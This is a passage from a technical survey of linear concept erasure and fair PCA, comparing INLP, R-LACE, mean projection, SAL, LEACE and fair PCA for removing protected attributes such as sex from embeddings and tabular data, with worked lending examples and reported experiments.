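Belrose and colleagues list another equivalent condition, that every linear classifier shows "statistical parity". Many researchers use this term to mean demographic parity, but the paper's appendix defines it as equal average outputs, and a linear predictor's output is its score. Equal average scores do not guarantee equal approval rates, as in the earlier example of logistic regression.

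Suppose that, after the projection, women's and men's scores are both normally distributed with mean 0, but the variance is 1 for women and 4 for men. The lender approves everyone whose score exceeds a threshold.

| Threshold | Women approved | Men approved |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 84.1% | 69.1% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 30.9% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% |

A lenient lender favours women and a strict one favours men, even though both groups have the same average score. *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (2019) points out that parity at one threshold does not imply parity at another. It therefore proposes "strong demographic parity", which requires the whole distribution of scores to be the same in every group.

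Knowing whether a person's score is above the threshold of 1 also helps predict their sex. If the groups are equal in size, guessing "man" above it and "woman" below it is right 57.5% of the time. The best single threshold, near 1.36, is right 58.1% of the time. A non-linear rule that guesses "man" when the score is above 1.36 or below −1.36 is right 66.1% of the time.

A linear rule can do better than chance here because accuracy is not a convex loss. The loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, however far the score is from the threshold. Suppose two men have scores of −3 and 1, and the rule predicts "man" for scores above zero. One prediction is wrong, so the average loss is 0.5, but the men's average score is −1, for which the loss is 1. This violates Jensen's inequality, so the proof does not apply to accuracy. Under a convex loss, the men with very low scores would add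 enough loss to cancel the gain from those with high scores.

Skewed data can make the leak much larger, because equal means rule out only a threshold that separates the groups perfectly. Suppose every woman has a value of 0, three-quarters of men have a value of 1, and the other quarter have −3. Both groups average 0, so the feature linearly guards sex. Yet a threshold of 0.5 identifies sex correctly 87.5% of the time when the groups are equal in size. The AUROC of the raw feature is 0.75, whereas in the normal example it was exactly 0.5 despite the unequal approval rates. If instead 99% of men had a value of 1 and the other 1% had −99, the same threshold would be right 99.5% of the time.

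The same weakness affects methods that limit the covariance between scores and the protected attribute during training. Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, show that shifting such a classifier's threshold leaves the covariance unchanged but can alter the gap in decision rates. They also trained a flexible classifier on 1,000 people from the Adult dataset. Tightening the covariance limit changed the gap only when they also forced the model to be simple. They attribute this to a flexible model's ability to satisfy the limit by greatly changing a few people's scores, much as one man in four balances the average in the example above.

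A guarantee about decisions needs a condition on accuracy. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) gives one for two groups of equal size. If no linear rule can guess the group with accuracy more than ε above 50%, then the approval rates of any linear yes-or-no classifier differ by at most 2ε between the groups. This is because an attacker could use the decision itself to guess the group, and would be right with a probability of one half plus half the gap in approval rates. At the threshold of 1 in the table, the gap is 15 percentage points, so this guess would be right 57.5% of the time.

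A logistic regression's failure to detect the group does not establish this condition. When the groups have equal means, the best logistic regression makes the same guess for every point, even where a threshold would be right 87.5% of the time. Jin and colleagues therefore treat the failure of one trained probe as evidence about that probe and sample only. They distinguish it from the failure of every linear classifier, and from full statistical independence, under which non-linear classifiers would also fail.

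### When equal means hide everything

Equal means do give full independence when the features of two groups follow normal distributions with the same covariance matrix, the table of all the features' variances and covariances. *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning* (Kleindessner, Russell and colleagues, 2023) proves this.

A mean and a covariance matrix determine a normal distribution. A linear map keeps both groups' distributions normal and changes their covariance matrices in the same way, so the matrices remain equal. If the map also makes the means equal, the two distributions are identical, and no classifier, linear or nonlinear, can tell the groups apart. In the lending example, women and men would have equal approval rates at every threshold if their scores had the same variance.

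The assumption of equal covariance is essential. Kleindessner and colleagues projected two normally distributed groups with very different covariance matrices from ten dimensions to two. After the projection the means coincided, but the groups were still distinguishable in a plot. Sometimes no projection can remove this difference, because a group that varies more than the other in every direction will still vary more after any projection that keeps at least one direction.

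Tables of yes-or-no columns are even further from the ideal case. Suppose women own either both a home and a car or neither, while men own exactly one of the two, and both combinations are equally common within each group. Half of each group owns a home and half owns a car, so the group means are equal and a linear map has nothing to remove. But anyone who looks at both columns together can still identify everyone's sex.

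Adding non-linear features and removing the group information from those as well can still leave the group detectable. In this example, the product of the two columns is 1 for people who own both and 0 for everyone else. It averages 0.5 among women and 0 among men, so a linear map can detect and delete the difference. But deleting the product column leaves the original two columns, from which a decision tree can reconstruct the product. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) raises this objection against methods that apply linear erasure to a large set of non-linear features. They protect only against linear attackers in the enlarged space, and would guarantee independence only if the enlarged features were approximately normal. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that blocking every non-linear attacker without destroying useful information is intractable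 unless the analyst knows in detail how the data arose.

### Attributes measured on a scale

For a numeric attribute such as age in years, the theorem covers only squared error. If age has zero covariance with the features, its best linear predictor under squared error is still a constant, but under other convex losses a linear predictor may do better than a constant.

For example, three tenants are aged 30, 30 and 60, and three homeowners are all 40. Both groups have a mean age of 40, so owning a home has zero covariance with age. Under absolute error, which is convex, the best constant prediction is 40 years, with an average error of 6.7 years. A linear predictor that predicts 30 for tenants and 40 for owners has an average error of 5 years.

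The proof fails because zero covariance with age does not equalise the means at every age. In this example, nobody aged 30 or 60 owns a home, and everyone aged 40 does. One solution is to divide age into bands and treat each band as a group. The full theorem then applies to the bands, but with k bands the projection may remove up to k − 1 directions, and differences within a band can remain.

### Classifiers with more than two outcomes

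A classifier that chooses among several classes, such as professions, usually computes one linear score per class, converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, and picks the most probable class. If the features guard the protected attribute, each score has the same average in every group. But picking the highest score is a nonlinear step, so the chosen class can still reveal the group.

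In the home and car example, suppose each column is 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", so that the four combinations are the corners of a square. Women are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and men are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). An insurer trains a classifier to choose among four policies, one suited to each combination. Each policy's score is a weighted sum of the two columns, with the coordinates of the matching corner as weights. A woman who owns both a home and a car scores 2 for the first policy, −2 for the policy at the opposite corner and 0 for the other two. Softmax gives the first policy a probability of 78%, or 99.5% if the insurer triples all the weights. Anyone who knows the chosen policy can tell the customer's sex with certainty, although no linear predictor of sex trained on the two columns could beat a constant guess under a convex loss.

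Ravfogel and colleagues generalise a similar four-cluster example. If linear boundaries divide the space into regions that each contain only one group, a softmax classifier with enough classes can recover the group almost perfectly. This result corrected an assumption in earlier work, including *Null It Out*, that a linear layer on top of guarded features could not leak the protected attribute.

For two classes and two groups, they prove that the predicted class reveals no more about the group than the features do. The proof assumes that the features are guarded against predictors that output one of two fixed probabilities, depending on whether the score is above or below a threshold. Equal group means are not enough to satisfy this assumption, as the example of normal distributions with different variances showed.

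They tested both situations on BERT embeddings of the Bias in Bios biographies, after fitting a projection to remove gender. For 15 pairs of professions, the predicted profession revealed little about gender. They then trained classifiers with more outputs to reveal as much about gender as possible, and 4 to 8 classes were enough to recover almost all the gender information. A classifier trained to predict professions may reveal much less about gender than one trained for that purpose. An analyst can check this by comparing how often the classifier assigns each profession to women and to men.

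## Choosing and computing the projection

If a projection removes the cross-covariance between the data and the group, no linear predictor can recover the group from the projected data. Many projections do this, but the methods for finding one differ greatly in how long they take and how much other information they remove. We compare them on one example.

Half of a lender's applicants are women and half are men. The lender records each applicant's income x₁ and savings x₂, in units that make both average zero over all applicants. Men's average income is 2 units higher than women's, but average savings are the same, so the difference between the group means is δ = (2, 0). Across all applicants, each feature has a variance of 2 and the covariance between the two is 1:

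Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 2]].

The accuracy figures for this example assume that both groups follow normal distributions with the same covariance matrix.

The cross-covariance with sex is (0.5, 0), so the projection has to delete the income direction. Whichever method the lender uses, the result can depend only on savings.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the method of *Null It Out*, finds directions by training classifiers.

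1. Train a linear classifier to predict the protected attribute from the features.
2. Treat the classifier's weights w as a direction, and project every point orthogonally onto the subspace at right angles to it. This subspace is the classifier's nullspace. Every point in it has a weighted sum of zero, so this classifier can no longer tell anyone apart.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected points and repeat, until the newest one does no better on held-out data than always guessing the largest group.

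One round is rarely enough, because the direction that best separates the groups usually differs from the direction between their means. In the example, the best classifier has weights proportional to (2, −1). It subtracts savings even though men and women save equally. People with high savings tend to have high incomes whatever their sex, and the subtraction removes this shared variation. The classifier is right 92% of the time, compared with 84% for one that uses income alone.

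Removing the direction (2, −1) puts every data point on the line through the origin and (1, 2). The group means still differ by (0.4, 0.8) on that line, and a new classifier trained to predict sex is right 61% of the time. A second round removes the line's direction too, which moves every point to the origin. The lender then has no usable data left, even though savings contained no information about sex.

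The type of classifier can make this worse. Many INLP experiments use a support vector machine, whose boundary is determined by the people nearest to it. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) point out in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* that such a boundary largely ignores people in the interior of each group, who may be the majority.

With two groups, each round removes one dimension. With more groups, the classifier has a set of weights for each group, so a round can remove as many dimensions as there are groups. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on word embeddings. On the biographies they ran 100 to 300 rounds, depending on how they turned the text into numbers. The 300 rounds were for BERT embeddings, which have 768 dimensions. The count may be that high partly because they refined the method by training each round's classifier on biographies from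 only one randomly chosen profession.

Running too many rounds is as much of a risk as running too few, because each extra round deletes a direction that may have nothing to do with the group. The accuracy test in step 3 is weak when one group is much larger than the other. A more direct check is whether the projected group means differ on held-out data by more than sampling error would explain.

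INLP still worked clearly better than choosing directions by hand. After ten rounds of INLP on the word embeddings, a linear classifier could identify a word's gender association 54.4% of the time, compared with 80.7% after deleting ten directions defined by word pairs such as "woman" and "man".

### Linear adversarial concept erasure

Two years later, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, looked for all the directions at once. Their method, R-LACE, fixes the number m of directions to delete. It then searches for the orthogonal projection P that leaves even the best linear classifier with as high a loss as possible. In symbols, the aim is

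max over P of ( min over w of E[L(z, w·Px)] ),

where L is a loss such as cross-entropy. Mathematicians call this a minimax game: one side sets the weights w to lower the loss, and the other sets P to raise it.

The usual way to solve such a problem is to adjust P in small steps, but a small step from a projection generally produces a matrix that is not a projection. For example, averaging the projection that deletes income with the one that deletes savings gives a matrix that halves both features and deletes neither.

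R-LACE relaxes the problem by allowing all such averages, which form a convex set called the Fantope. These are the symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues (the factors by which they stretch or shrink points along their main directions) all lie between 0 and 1 and add up to d − m, where d is the number of features. The paper gives this sum as m, which is the correct value for I − P, the part that the projection deletes. The algorithm then works as follows.

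1. Move the weights w a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.
2. Move P a small step in the direction that raises it.
3. Return P to the Fantope. Subtract the same amount from every eigenvalue, then raise any negative result to 0 and lower any result above 1 to 1. Choose the amount so that the eigenvalues have the right sum.
4. After many repetitions, keep the d − m main directions with the largest eigenvalues and delete the others, which turns P back into a true projection.

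As an example of step 3, suppose there are three features and one direction to delete, so the eigenvalues must add up to 2. If they start as 1.3, 0.9 and 0.2, subtracting 0.05 from each and applying the limits gives 1, 0.85 and 0.15.

The relaxed problem is still hard to solve. For fixed weights, the score w·Px is linear in P, so cross-entropy is convex in P, and maximising a convex function can end at a solution that is only locally best. The paper instead describes the relaxed game as convex for the classifier and concave for the projection, which would make it well behaved. The researchers saw the loss fluctuate instead of settling. On word embeddings they ran 50,000 steps. After every 1,000 steps they froze P, trained a fresh classifier on the projected data and recorded its loss, and at the end they kept the P with the highest loss. In all their experiments this produced a projection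 that reduced the classifier's accuracy to about chance.

R-LACE also showed how much INLP deleted unnecessarily. The table gives a linear classifier's accuracy in identifying gender from the biographies' BERT embeddings, which the researchers had first compressed to 300 dimensions.

| Method | Directions deleted | Accuracy for gender |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.3% |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0% |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2% |
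| R-LACE | 1 | 52.5% |
| Always guessing the larger group | – | 53.5% |

Because INLP needed dozens to hundreds of rounds to remove gender information, *Null It Out* concluded that gender occupies that many directions. Ravfogel and colleagues later concluded that one direction is enough.

For two groups, the theorem on equal means shows that that direction is the difference between the group means. R-LACE therefore takes thousands of steps to approximate a direction that can be computed directly.

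### Mean projection

Haghighatkhah and colleagues proposed doing exactly that. Mean projection deletes the difference δ between the group means with an orthogonal projection:

x′ = x − δ (δ·x)/(δ·δ).

In the example, this sends (x₁, x₂) to (0, x₂), which removes income and leaves savings unchanged. The average squared distance that applicants move is the variance of income, which is 2.

The researchers compared mean projection with INLP by repeating the word-embedding experiments from *Null It Out*, which used the 7,500 most male-associated and 7,500 most female-associated words in GloVe, a widely used set of word embeddings. One mean projection reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 50.6%, while INLP needed 14 rounds to do the same. The researchers also compared the projection with the full 35 rounds of INLP.

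| Measure | Original embeddings | After one mean projection | After 35 rounds of INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed neighbours of 40 random words (of 120) | – | 8 | 43 |
| Changed neighbours of 22 first names (of 66) | – | 24 | 56 |
| Correlation with human ratings of word similarity | 0.373 | 0.385 | 0.489 |

INLP disturbed the embeddings much more than mean projection did. Of the new neighbours it gave to the first names, 46 were not normally spelled names. A non-linear classifier could also identify gender slightly more often after INLP.

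INLP's higher correlation with human ratings came mostly from having fewer dimensions and had little to do with its later rounds removing subtler traces of gender. The researchers tested this by following one mean projection with 34 projections along random directions. Over 500 runs, the correlation averaged 0.478, close to INLP's 0.489. Random projections alone raised it to 0.447. In tests of gender stereotypes, random projections after mean projection also reproduced most of the apparent benefit of INLP's later rounds.

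As with every method based on averages, a few extreme people can distort mean projection by moving a group's mean a long way. In the earlier example, a feature was 0 for every woman, 1 for most men and −3 for the rest. The group means are equal, so mean projection has nothing to delete, even though a threshold identifies most people's sex. INLP would not help, because logistic regression and support vector machines minimise convex losses, and a constant guess is the best linear predictor here under any convex loss.

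For such data, Haghighatkhah and colleagues suggest replacing the mean with the Tukey median, a version of the median for several dimensions. The depth of a point is the smallest number of data points on either side of any flat cut through it, and the Tukey median is the deepest point. In the example with the outlying men, the medians are 0 and 1, so the method would delete the feature. They prove that after this projection, every linear classifier makes at least as many errors as the smaller of the two medians' depths. This guarantee is weak in many dimensions. For 7,500 words per group in 300 dimensions, it ensures only 25 errors. The Tukey median also takes so much computation in high dimensions that the researchers recommend the mean.

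### Spectral attribute removal

With three or more groups, the analyst has to delete several differences between means. Deleting them one at a time works only if the analyst remeasures each difference after the previous projection, because each projection changes the remaining differences. *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) introduced spectral attribute removal (SAL), which deletes all the differences together.

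SAL starts from the cross-covariance matrix, which has one row per feature and one column per group. Singular value decomposition of this matrix gives perpendicular directions in feature space, each with a singular value that measures how strongly the direction covaries with the groups. SAL deletes the directions with the largest singular values. With k groups and centred data, at most k − 1 singular values are nonzero.

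An analyst using SAL has to decide how many directions to delete. Shao and colleagues stop once the next singular value is smaller than the largest by a chosen factor, which can leave small differences between the groups. Belrose and colleagues show in *LEACE* that SAL guarantees linear guardedness if it deletes every direction with a nonzero singular value. This version, which they call full-rank SAL, is the same as mean projection when there are two groups.

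SAL can fail badly on data that are not centred. Suppose the lender records savings without subtracting the average, which is 10 units, and codes sex as two columns of zeros and ones. Each column of the uncentred matrix is half of one group's mean, ½(−1, 10) or ½(1, 10). The largest singular value corresponds to savings, which has the same average in both groups, and the second largest corresponds to income. If the lender deletes one direction, it loses savings and keeps the entire income gap. Centring either the features or the group columns prevents this.

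The same problem may explain an odd result in Shao and colleagues' experiments. A classifier still identified gender perfectly after they deleted one direction from word embeddings, but its accuracy fell to 50.2% after they deleted two. With centred data and two groups, deleting the first direction should have been enough.

Shao and colleagues also measured how long each method takes to fit. On the same processor, SAL took 0.03 to 0.37 seconds, while INLP took 50 seconds to 100 minutes.

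SAL can also work with fewer group labels. In one experiment, Shao and colleagues trained a classifier to judge the sentiment of 100,000 tweets but used only 5,000 racial group labels to fit the projection. The classifier was 72–76% accurate on the original embeddings, depending on how strongly sentiment and race were associated. Its accuracy fell by at most one percentage point with SAL, but fell to 57–59% with INLP, not far above chance. INLP probably did worse because its race classifiers, trained on few examples in many dimensions, fit noise, so many of its rounds deleted directions that had little to do with race.

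### LEACE

Mean projection and full-rank SAL delete only what they must, but they still change the remaining data more than necessary. The example shows why. Any valid projection has to replace income with some multiple of savings, cx₂, because nothing else survives. The average squared error of this replacement is

E[(x₁ − cx₂)²] = 2 − 2c + 2c².

Mean projection sets c to 0, which gives an error of 2. The best choice is c = ½, the slope from a regression of income on savings, which reduces the error to 1.5. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) uses this value and sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₂/2, x₂). It deletes the same direction as mean projection but replaces each person's income with the best guess from their savings.

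This map is oblique because it moves points horizontally onto the sloping line through (1, 2) rather than perpendicularly onto the savings axis. An oblique projection can change the data less than an orthogonal one, even though an orthogonal projection moves each point to the nearest point of its target, because the condition for guardedness fixes only the direction to delete and leaves the choice of target open. Income and savings are correlated, so the applicants are closer on average to the sloping line than to the savings axis, even measured horizontally. An individual applicant may still move further. For example, an applicant at (0, 2) stays put under mean projection but moves to (1, 2) under LEACE.

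With many features, LEACE performs all these regressions at once in three steps.

1. **Whiten.** Subtract the mean from each feature, then multiply by W = Σ^(−1/2), the matrix that makes the features uncorrelated with variance 1. Here W = [[0.789, −0.211], [−0.211, 0.789]], which turns the mean difference (2, 0) into (1.58, −0.42).
2. **Project.** Delete the whitened mean difference with an orthogonal projection. With several groups, delete every direction of the whitened cross-covariance.
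3. **Unwhiten.** Multiply by the inverse of W, then add the mean back.

An applicant at (3, 2) moves to (1.94, 0.94) after whitening, to (0.37, 1.37) after the projection, and to (1, 2) after reversing the whitening. If Σ has no inverse, for example because one column is the sum of others, a pseudoinverse replaces the inverse, and directions with no variance stay unchanged.

Each new feature must be a linear combination of the old ones that is uncorrelated with the protected attribute, and it should be as close as possible to the feature it replaces. Whitening works because two linear combinations of whitened features are uncorrelated exactly when their weight vectors are perpendicular, so an orthogonal projection gives the closest permitted combination. This projection gives the best replacement for each feature separately, so the result doesn't depend on how the analyst weights the features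 when measuring distance.

For two groups, the steps reduce to a short formula that makes the methods easy to compare. Let w be the weights from a linear regression of the protected attribute on the features. In the example, w is proportional to (2, −1).

| Method | Formula for centred features | Applicant at (3, 2) moves to | Average squared change | Remaining difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
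| INLP, one round | x − w (w·x)/(w·w) | (1.4, 2.8) | 1.2 | (0.4, 0.8) |
| INLP, two rounds | deletes everything | (0, 0) | 4 | (0, 0) |
| Mean projection | x − δ (δ·x)/(δ·δ) | (0, 2) | 2 | (0, 0) |
| LEACE | x − δ (w·x)/(w·δ) | (1, 2) | 1.5 | (0, 0) |

INLP moves each person's data point along the classifier's weights, which is the wrong direction for equalising the group means. Mean projection moves it in the right direction, but sets the distance by income alone. LEACE uses the same direction as mean projection but sets the distance by the classifier's score, so the data point of someone whose high income fits their high savings moves less.

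Fitting LEACE requires only averages and covariances, which a program can compute batch by batch without storing the whole dataset. On BERT embeddings of the biographies, Belrose and colleagues found it about a hundred times faster than R-LACE. Of the methods they tested, only LEACE reduced a linear classifier exactly to chance with a small change to the embeddings, although R-LACE came close.

The difference from INLP is largest when there are many groups. In the part-of-speech experiment described earlier, INLP removed 360 dimensions, because each of its 20 rounds trained a set of weights for each of the 18 groups, while LEACE removed only 17. The experiment deleted part-of-speech information from one layer at a time to find where BERT uses it to predict missing words. With LEACE, the damage was mild up to layer 8 and greatest in layer 11, whereas with INLP it was greatest in layer 6. Since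 INLP had removed hundreds of other dimensions, its result is weak evidence about where BERT uses parts of speech.

LEACE is still a standard method. In November 2026, He and colleagues used it as their main tool to remove attributes from embeddings of photographs and chest X-rays.

### A version that is not linear

EleutherAI later derived free-form LEACE, which makes the smallest change that any function of the features can make while equalising the group means. Let f(x) be the true probability that a person with features x belongs to group 1, and q that group's share of the population. For two groups, the formula is

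x′ = x − Cov(x, z) (f(x) − q)/Var(f(x)).

Each person's data still moves along the difference between the means, but the distance now depends on a probability instead of a linear score. In the example, the average squared change falls from 1.5 to about 1.3. Oracle LEACE, which uses each person's actual group, would reduce it to 1.

To get this small gain, the analyst has to estimate f, which EleutherAI calls a non-trivial problem in high dimensions and suggests solving with a neural network. A poor estimate may leave the means unequal. Free-form LEACE can also make it easier for a non-linear classifier to recover the group than ordinary LEACE does. In the example, ordinary LEACE makes the distributions for men and women identical, because both are normal with the same covariance matrix. Free-form LEACE equalises only the means and leaves the distributions with different shapes.

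### When the smaller change matters

Mean projection and LEACE both keep only savings in the example, and choosing between them often makes no difference to the lender's predictions. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) prove in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* that if two projections delete the same directions, a linear or logistic regression trained afterwards without a penalty on its weights makes identical predictions from either. This is because a linear map can convert one projected dataset into the other. In the example, the lender's regression can produce any multiple of savings from either (0, x₂) or (x₂/2, x₂).

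The choice of projection matters, for example, when a regression penalises large weights, as many do to avoid fitting noise. If the penalty is on squared weights, the same prediction incurs a 20% smaller penalty after LEACE in the example, because the model can spread the prediction over two columns. The model will therefore shrink its predictions less.

The difference is larger when the later model cannot be retrained. Belrose and colleagues tested this by deleting part-of-speech information at the input of every layer in seven language models. They fitted the projections one layer at a time, because changing one layer alters the inputs to all later layers. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, the average error in predicting text rose from 0.69 bits per byte to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with full-rank SAL. Predicting each word fragment from its overall frequency alone gives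 an error of 2.90, which is lower than the error with SAL. Deleting the same number of random directions had no measurable effect. SAL raised the error more than LEACE in all seven models, although part of the gap may arise because SAL does not add the mean back.

Orthogonal projections have the advantage of never making a vector longer. LEACE can, as when it moves the applicant at (0, 2) to (1, 2). In some language models, LEACE made the embeddings grow from layer to layer until the calculation failed. Belrose and colleagues solved this by checking the total variance after the projection. If it had increased, they mixed LEACE with the orthogonal projection just enough to restore the original value. The mixture still guards the attribute, because any weighted average of two matrices that delete the cross-covariance deletes it too.

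LEACE can also change the distances between people. Two applicants with the same income whose savings differ by 2 units are 2 units apart before LEACE and 2.24 afterwards. This matters for methods that search for similar items. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025), which applies LEACE to document embeddings, warns that the projection changes the geometry of the information it keeps and might bias measures of similarity. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) avoids oblique maps by using an orthogonal version of LEACE as the first stage of a method that also targets non-linear differences.

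### Which method to use

Mean projection is enough for two groups and a linear model that will be retrained without a penalty, and it can be checked by hand. LEACE is the better default when the later model is frozen or penalises large weights, provided there are enough people to estimate the covariance matrix reliably. With fewer people than features, whitening magnifies directions whose variance is poorly estimated, so an orthogonal projection is probably safer. There is now little reason to use INLP or R-LACE except to reproduce earlier results.

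| Method | What fitting requires | Dimensions lost with k groups | Linear guardedness on the fitting data | Computing cost | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Group labels, repeated training and a stopping rule | 1 per round for two groups, otherwise up to k per round | Approximate | Minutes to hours | Deletes many unrelated directions |
| R-LACE | Group labels and a chosen number of directions | The chosen number | Approximate | Tens of thousands of training steps | May not converge |
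| Mean projection | Group means | At most k − 1 | Exact | One pass through the data | Changes the features more than necessary |
| Full-rank SAL | Centred cross-covariance | At most k − 1 | Exact | Typically under a second | Changes the features more than necessary |
| LEACE | Cross-covariance and full covariance matrix | At most k − 1 | Exact | About a hundredth of R-LACE's | Can lengthen vectors and distort distances |
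| Free-form LEACE | An estimate of each person's group probabilities | Usually none, as the map is not linear | Exact only if the estimate is | Training a non-linear model | Can leave more non-linear information |

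## Reducing dimensions and removing group information together

Mean projection and LEACE delete as few directions as they can, so a 768-dimensional embedding still has 767 dimensions after either method removes the mean difference between two groups. Analysts often want far fewer dimensions, to save memory or avoid fitting noise. The usual tool is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the k-dimensional subspace with the smallest reconstruction error, defined as the average squared distance between the points and their nearest points in the subspace. By Pythagoras' theorem, minimising this error is the same as keeping as much variance as possible. The k eigenvectors of the covariance matrix with the largest eigenvalues span the best subspace, and a person's coordinates along them are their principal components.

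PCA takes no account of groups. A large difference between men's and women's averages adds to the variance, so PCA tends to keep it. The task here is to choose k dimensions that keep as much variance as possible while no linear predictor can detect the group. (In this section k is the number of dimensions kept, and m is the number of groups.)

### Two aims that share a name

Researchers use "fair PCA" for two different things. Samadi, Tantipongpipat and colleagues (2018), in *The Price of Fair PCA*, found that PCA can have a larger reconstruction error for one group than another, for example for women than for men, even when the data contain similar numbers of both. They use the term for finding a subspace that represents both groups about equally well.

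A projection can give two groups the same reconstruction error and still reveal each person's group. Suppose two women are at (−3, 1) and (−3, −1) and two men are at (3, 1) and (3, −1). PCA with one dimension keeps the horizontal axis. Everyone's squared error is 1, but the remaining coordinate is −3 for both women and 3 for both men, so it reveals everyone's sex.

Recent papers have developed new methods for equal reconstruction. In *Fair PCA, One Component at a Time* (2025), each fair component is the leading eigenvector of a weighted average of the groups' covariance matrices. Xu, Yang and Wood (2026), in *Fairness-Regularized Principal Component Analysis*, compare each group's error with the lowest error possible for that group alone. They show that, under certain conditions, the solution is ordinary PCA with more weight on the badly represented group. The computation has also become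 much faster. The original algorithm solves a semidefinite programme, an optimisation over matrices with no negative eigenvalues. Its running time grows with the number of features to the power 6.5, according to *Achieving Fair PCA Using Joint Eigenvalue Decomposition* (2025), so doubling the features would multiply the time by about 90. Shen, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Convexity of Fair PCA and Fast Solver via Eigenvalue Optimization*, report a solver that runs eight times faster than the semidefinite approach and takes at most 85% longer than ordinary PCA.

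Kleindessner and colleagues tried Samadi's method on the Adult data and trained a non-linear classifier on the result. With two dimensions, the gap between men's and women's rates of positive predictions was 0.14, compared with 0.20 after ordinary PCA. With ten dimensions, the gap was larger than after ordinary PCA (0.18 compared with 0.16). Hiding the group requires the other kind of fair PCA, which the rest of this section describes.

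### Matching means, covariances or whole distributions

In *Convex Formulations for Fair Principal Component Analysis*, Olfat and Aswani (2018) measure how well an attacker could predict sex from the compressed data. For each classifier the attacker might use, they find the threshold at which the shares of men and women labeled "man" differ most. If that difference is at most 0.1 for every classifier of a given type, then no classifier of that type, whatever its purpose, can have approval rates for men and women that differ by more than 10 percentage points. This guarantee is stronger than equal average scores because it covers every threshold.

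It is also hard to optimise directly. Olfat and Aswani instead derive an upper bound for normally distributed data, which is lowest when the groups have equal means and covariances after the projection. They limit the differences in means and covariances in a semidefinite programme. The programme relaxes the projection to a matrix with eigenvalues between 0 and 1, much as R-LACE does, and keeps the k main directions of the solution. Their proof that this last step loses nothing applies only to PCA without the fairness limits.

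In tests on 15 datasets, the method reduced each dataset to five dimensions. On Adult, a linear attacker's largest gap fell from 0.54 after ordinary PCA to 0.14 with matched means, and to 0.07 with matched covariances as well. For a non-linear attacker, the figures were 0.54, 0.35 and 0.15. The share of variance kept fell from 11.4% to 9.3% and then 5.3%. On a recidivism dataset, however, matching covariances as well as means raised the non-linear attacker's gap from 0.16 to 0.21.

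Fair PCA doesn't require an outcome y, so it also suits tasks such as clustering. Olfat and Aswani used activity-tracker readings from about 6,000 women to simulate an insurer that groups customers by their daily routine. After ordinary PCA, women over 40 made up 43%, 33% and 9% of the three clusters. Matching the groups' means changed these shares to 34%, 39% and 33%, and matching their covariances as well brought all three to between 35% and 38%.

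Data can reveal a person's group even when the groups have equal means and covariances. Suppose half of the women have a value of −1 and half have 1, while three quarters of the men have 0 and an eighth each have −2 and 2. Both groups have mean 0 and variance 1, yet the value always reveals a person's sex. *Fast and Efficient MMD-based Fair PCA via Optimization over Stiefel Manifold* (2021) therefore tries to match whole distributions by minimising the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares how similar people are within groups and between groups. With a suitable measure of similarity, the MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical. The algorithm searches step by step through the possible sets of k perpendicular directions, which form a curved space called a manifold.

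### Ordinary PCA inside a smaller space

Kleindessner and colleagues require only equal means, which leaves a problem with an exact solution. For two groups, the steps are as follows.

1. Centre the features and the column of group labels, and compute the cross-covariance between them.
2. Find d − 1 perpendicular directions of length 1 that are all at right angles to the cross-covariance. These span its nullspace. Put them in the columns of a matrix R.
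3. Express everyone's data in these d − 1 coordinates and run ordinary PCA on them. Put the k leading eigenvectors in the columns of a matrix Λ.
4. Multiply the two matrices to get U = RΛ. A person's new features are Uᵀx.

Every set of k directions that equalises the group means lies in the nullspace, so running PCA within the nullspace finds the best such set. The method is therefore mean projection followed by PCA. For n people, its running time is of order nd² + d³, the same as for PCA alone.

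Removing group information before reducing dimensions can preserve more variance than removing it afterwards. Suppose the lender from the previous section adds a third feature, years in the current job, with a variance of 1.5. It has the same average for men and women and is uncorrelated with income and savings. Ordinary PCA with two dimensions keeps years in the job and the sum of income and savings (suitably scaled, with a variance of 3). The sum differs between men and women, so the lender then has to delete it, which leaves only years in the job, with its variance of 1.5. Fair PCA first discards income and then picks the single direction with the most variance from what remains, which is savings, with a variance of 2.

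Hiding m groups removes up to m − 1 of the d dimensions, so a solution with k dimensions always exists if k is at most d − m + 1. With several protected attributes, the numbers of removed dimensions add up. In a table with 11 features, hiding sex (two groups), age band (three) and race (four) removes up to 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 dimensions and leaves at least five. Hiding sex and race separately can miss differences between their combinations, just as residualising can. Treating each of the eight combinations as a group would equalise their means, but would remove up to seven dimensions instead of four.

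### The accuracy dial

To let users give up some parity for accuracy, Kleindessner and colleagues append a shrunken copy of the ordinary principal components to the fair ones:

(U_fairᵀx, λ U_ordinaryᵀx), with λ between 0 and 1.

At λ = 0 the copy contains only zeros, and at λ = 1 the later model receives everything ordinary PCA would have given it.

For any λ strictly between 0 and 1, the ordinary components are smaller but still contain all their group information. A linear model without a penalty on its weights can undo the shrinking by multiplying the weights on these components by 1/λ. If the model has a penalty on squared weights, then at λ = 0.1 the penalty for using an ordinary component to the same effect is 100 times as large as it would be at full size, so the model relies mainly on the fair components. The shrinking does not affect a decision tree, because the tree only compares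 each feature with a threshold, and the threshold shrinks with the feature. It also does not protect data that an organisation gives to others, since a recipient can rescale the columns.

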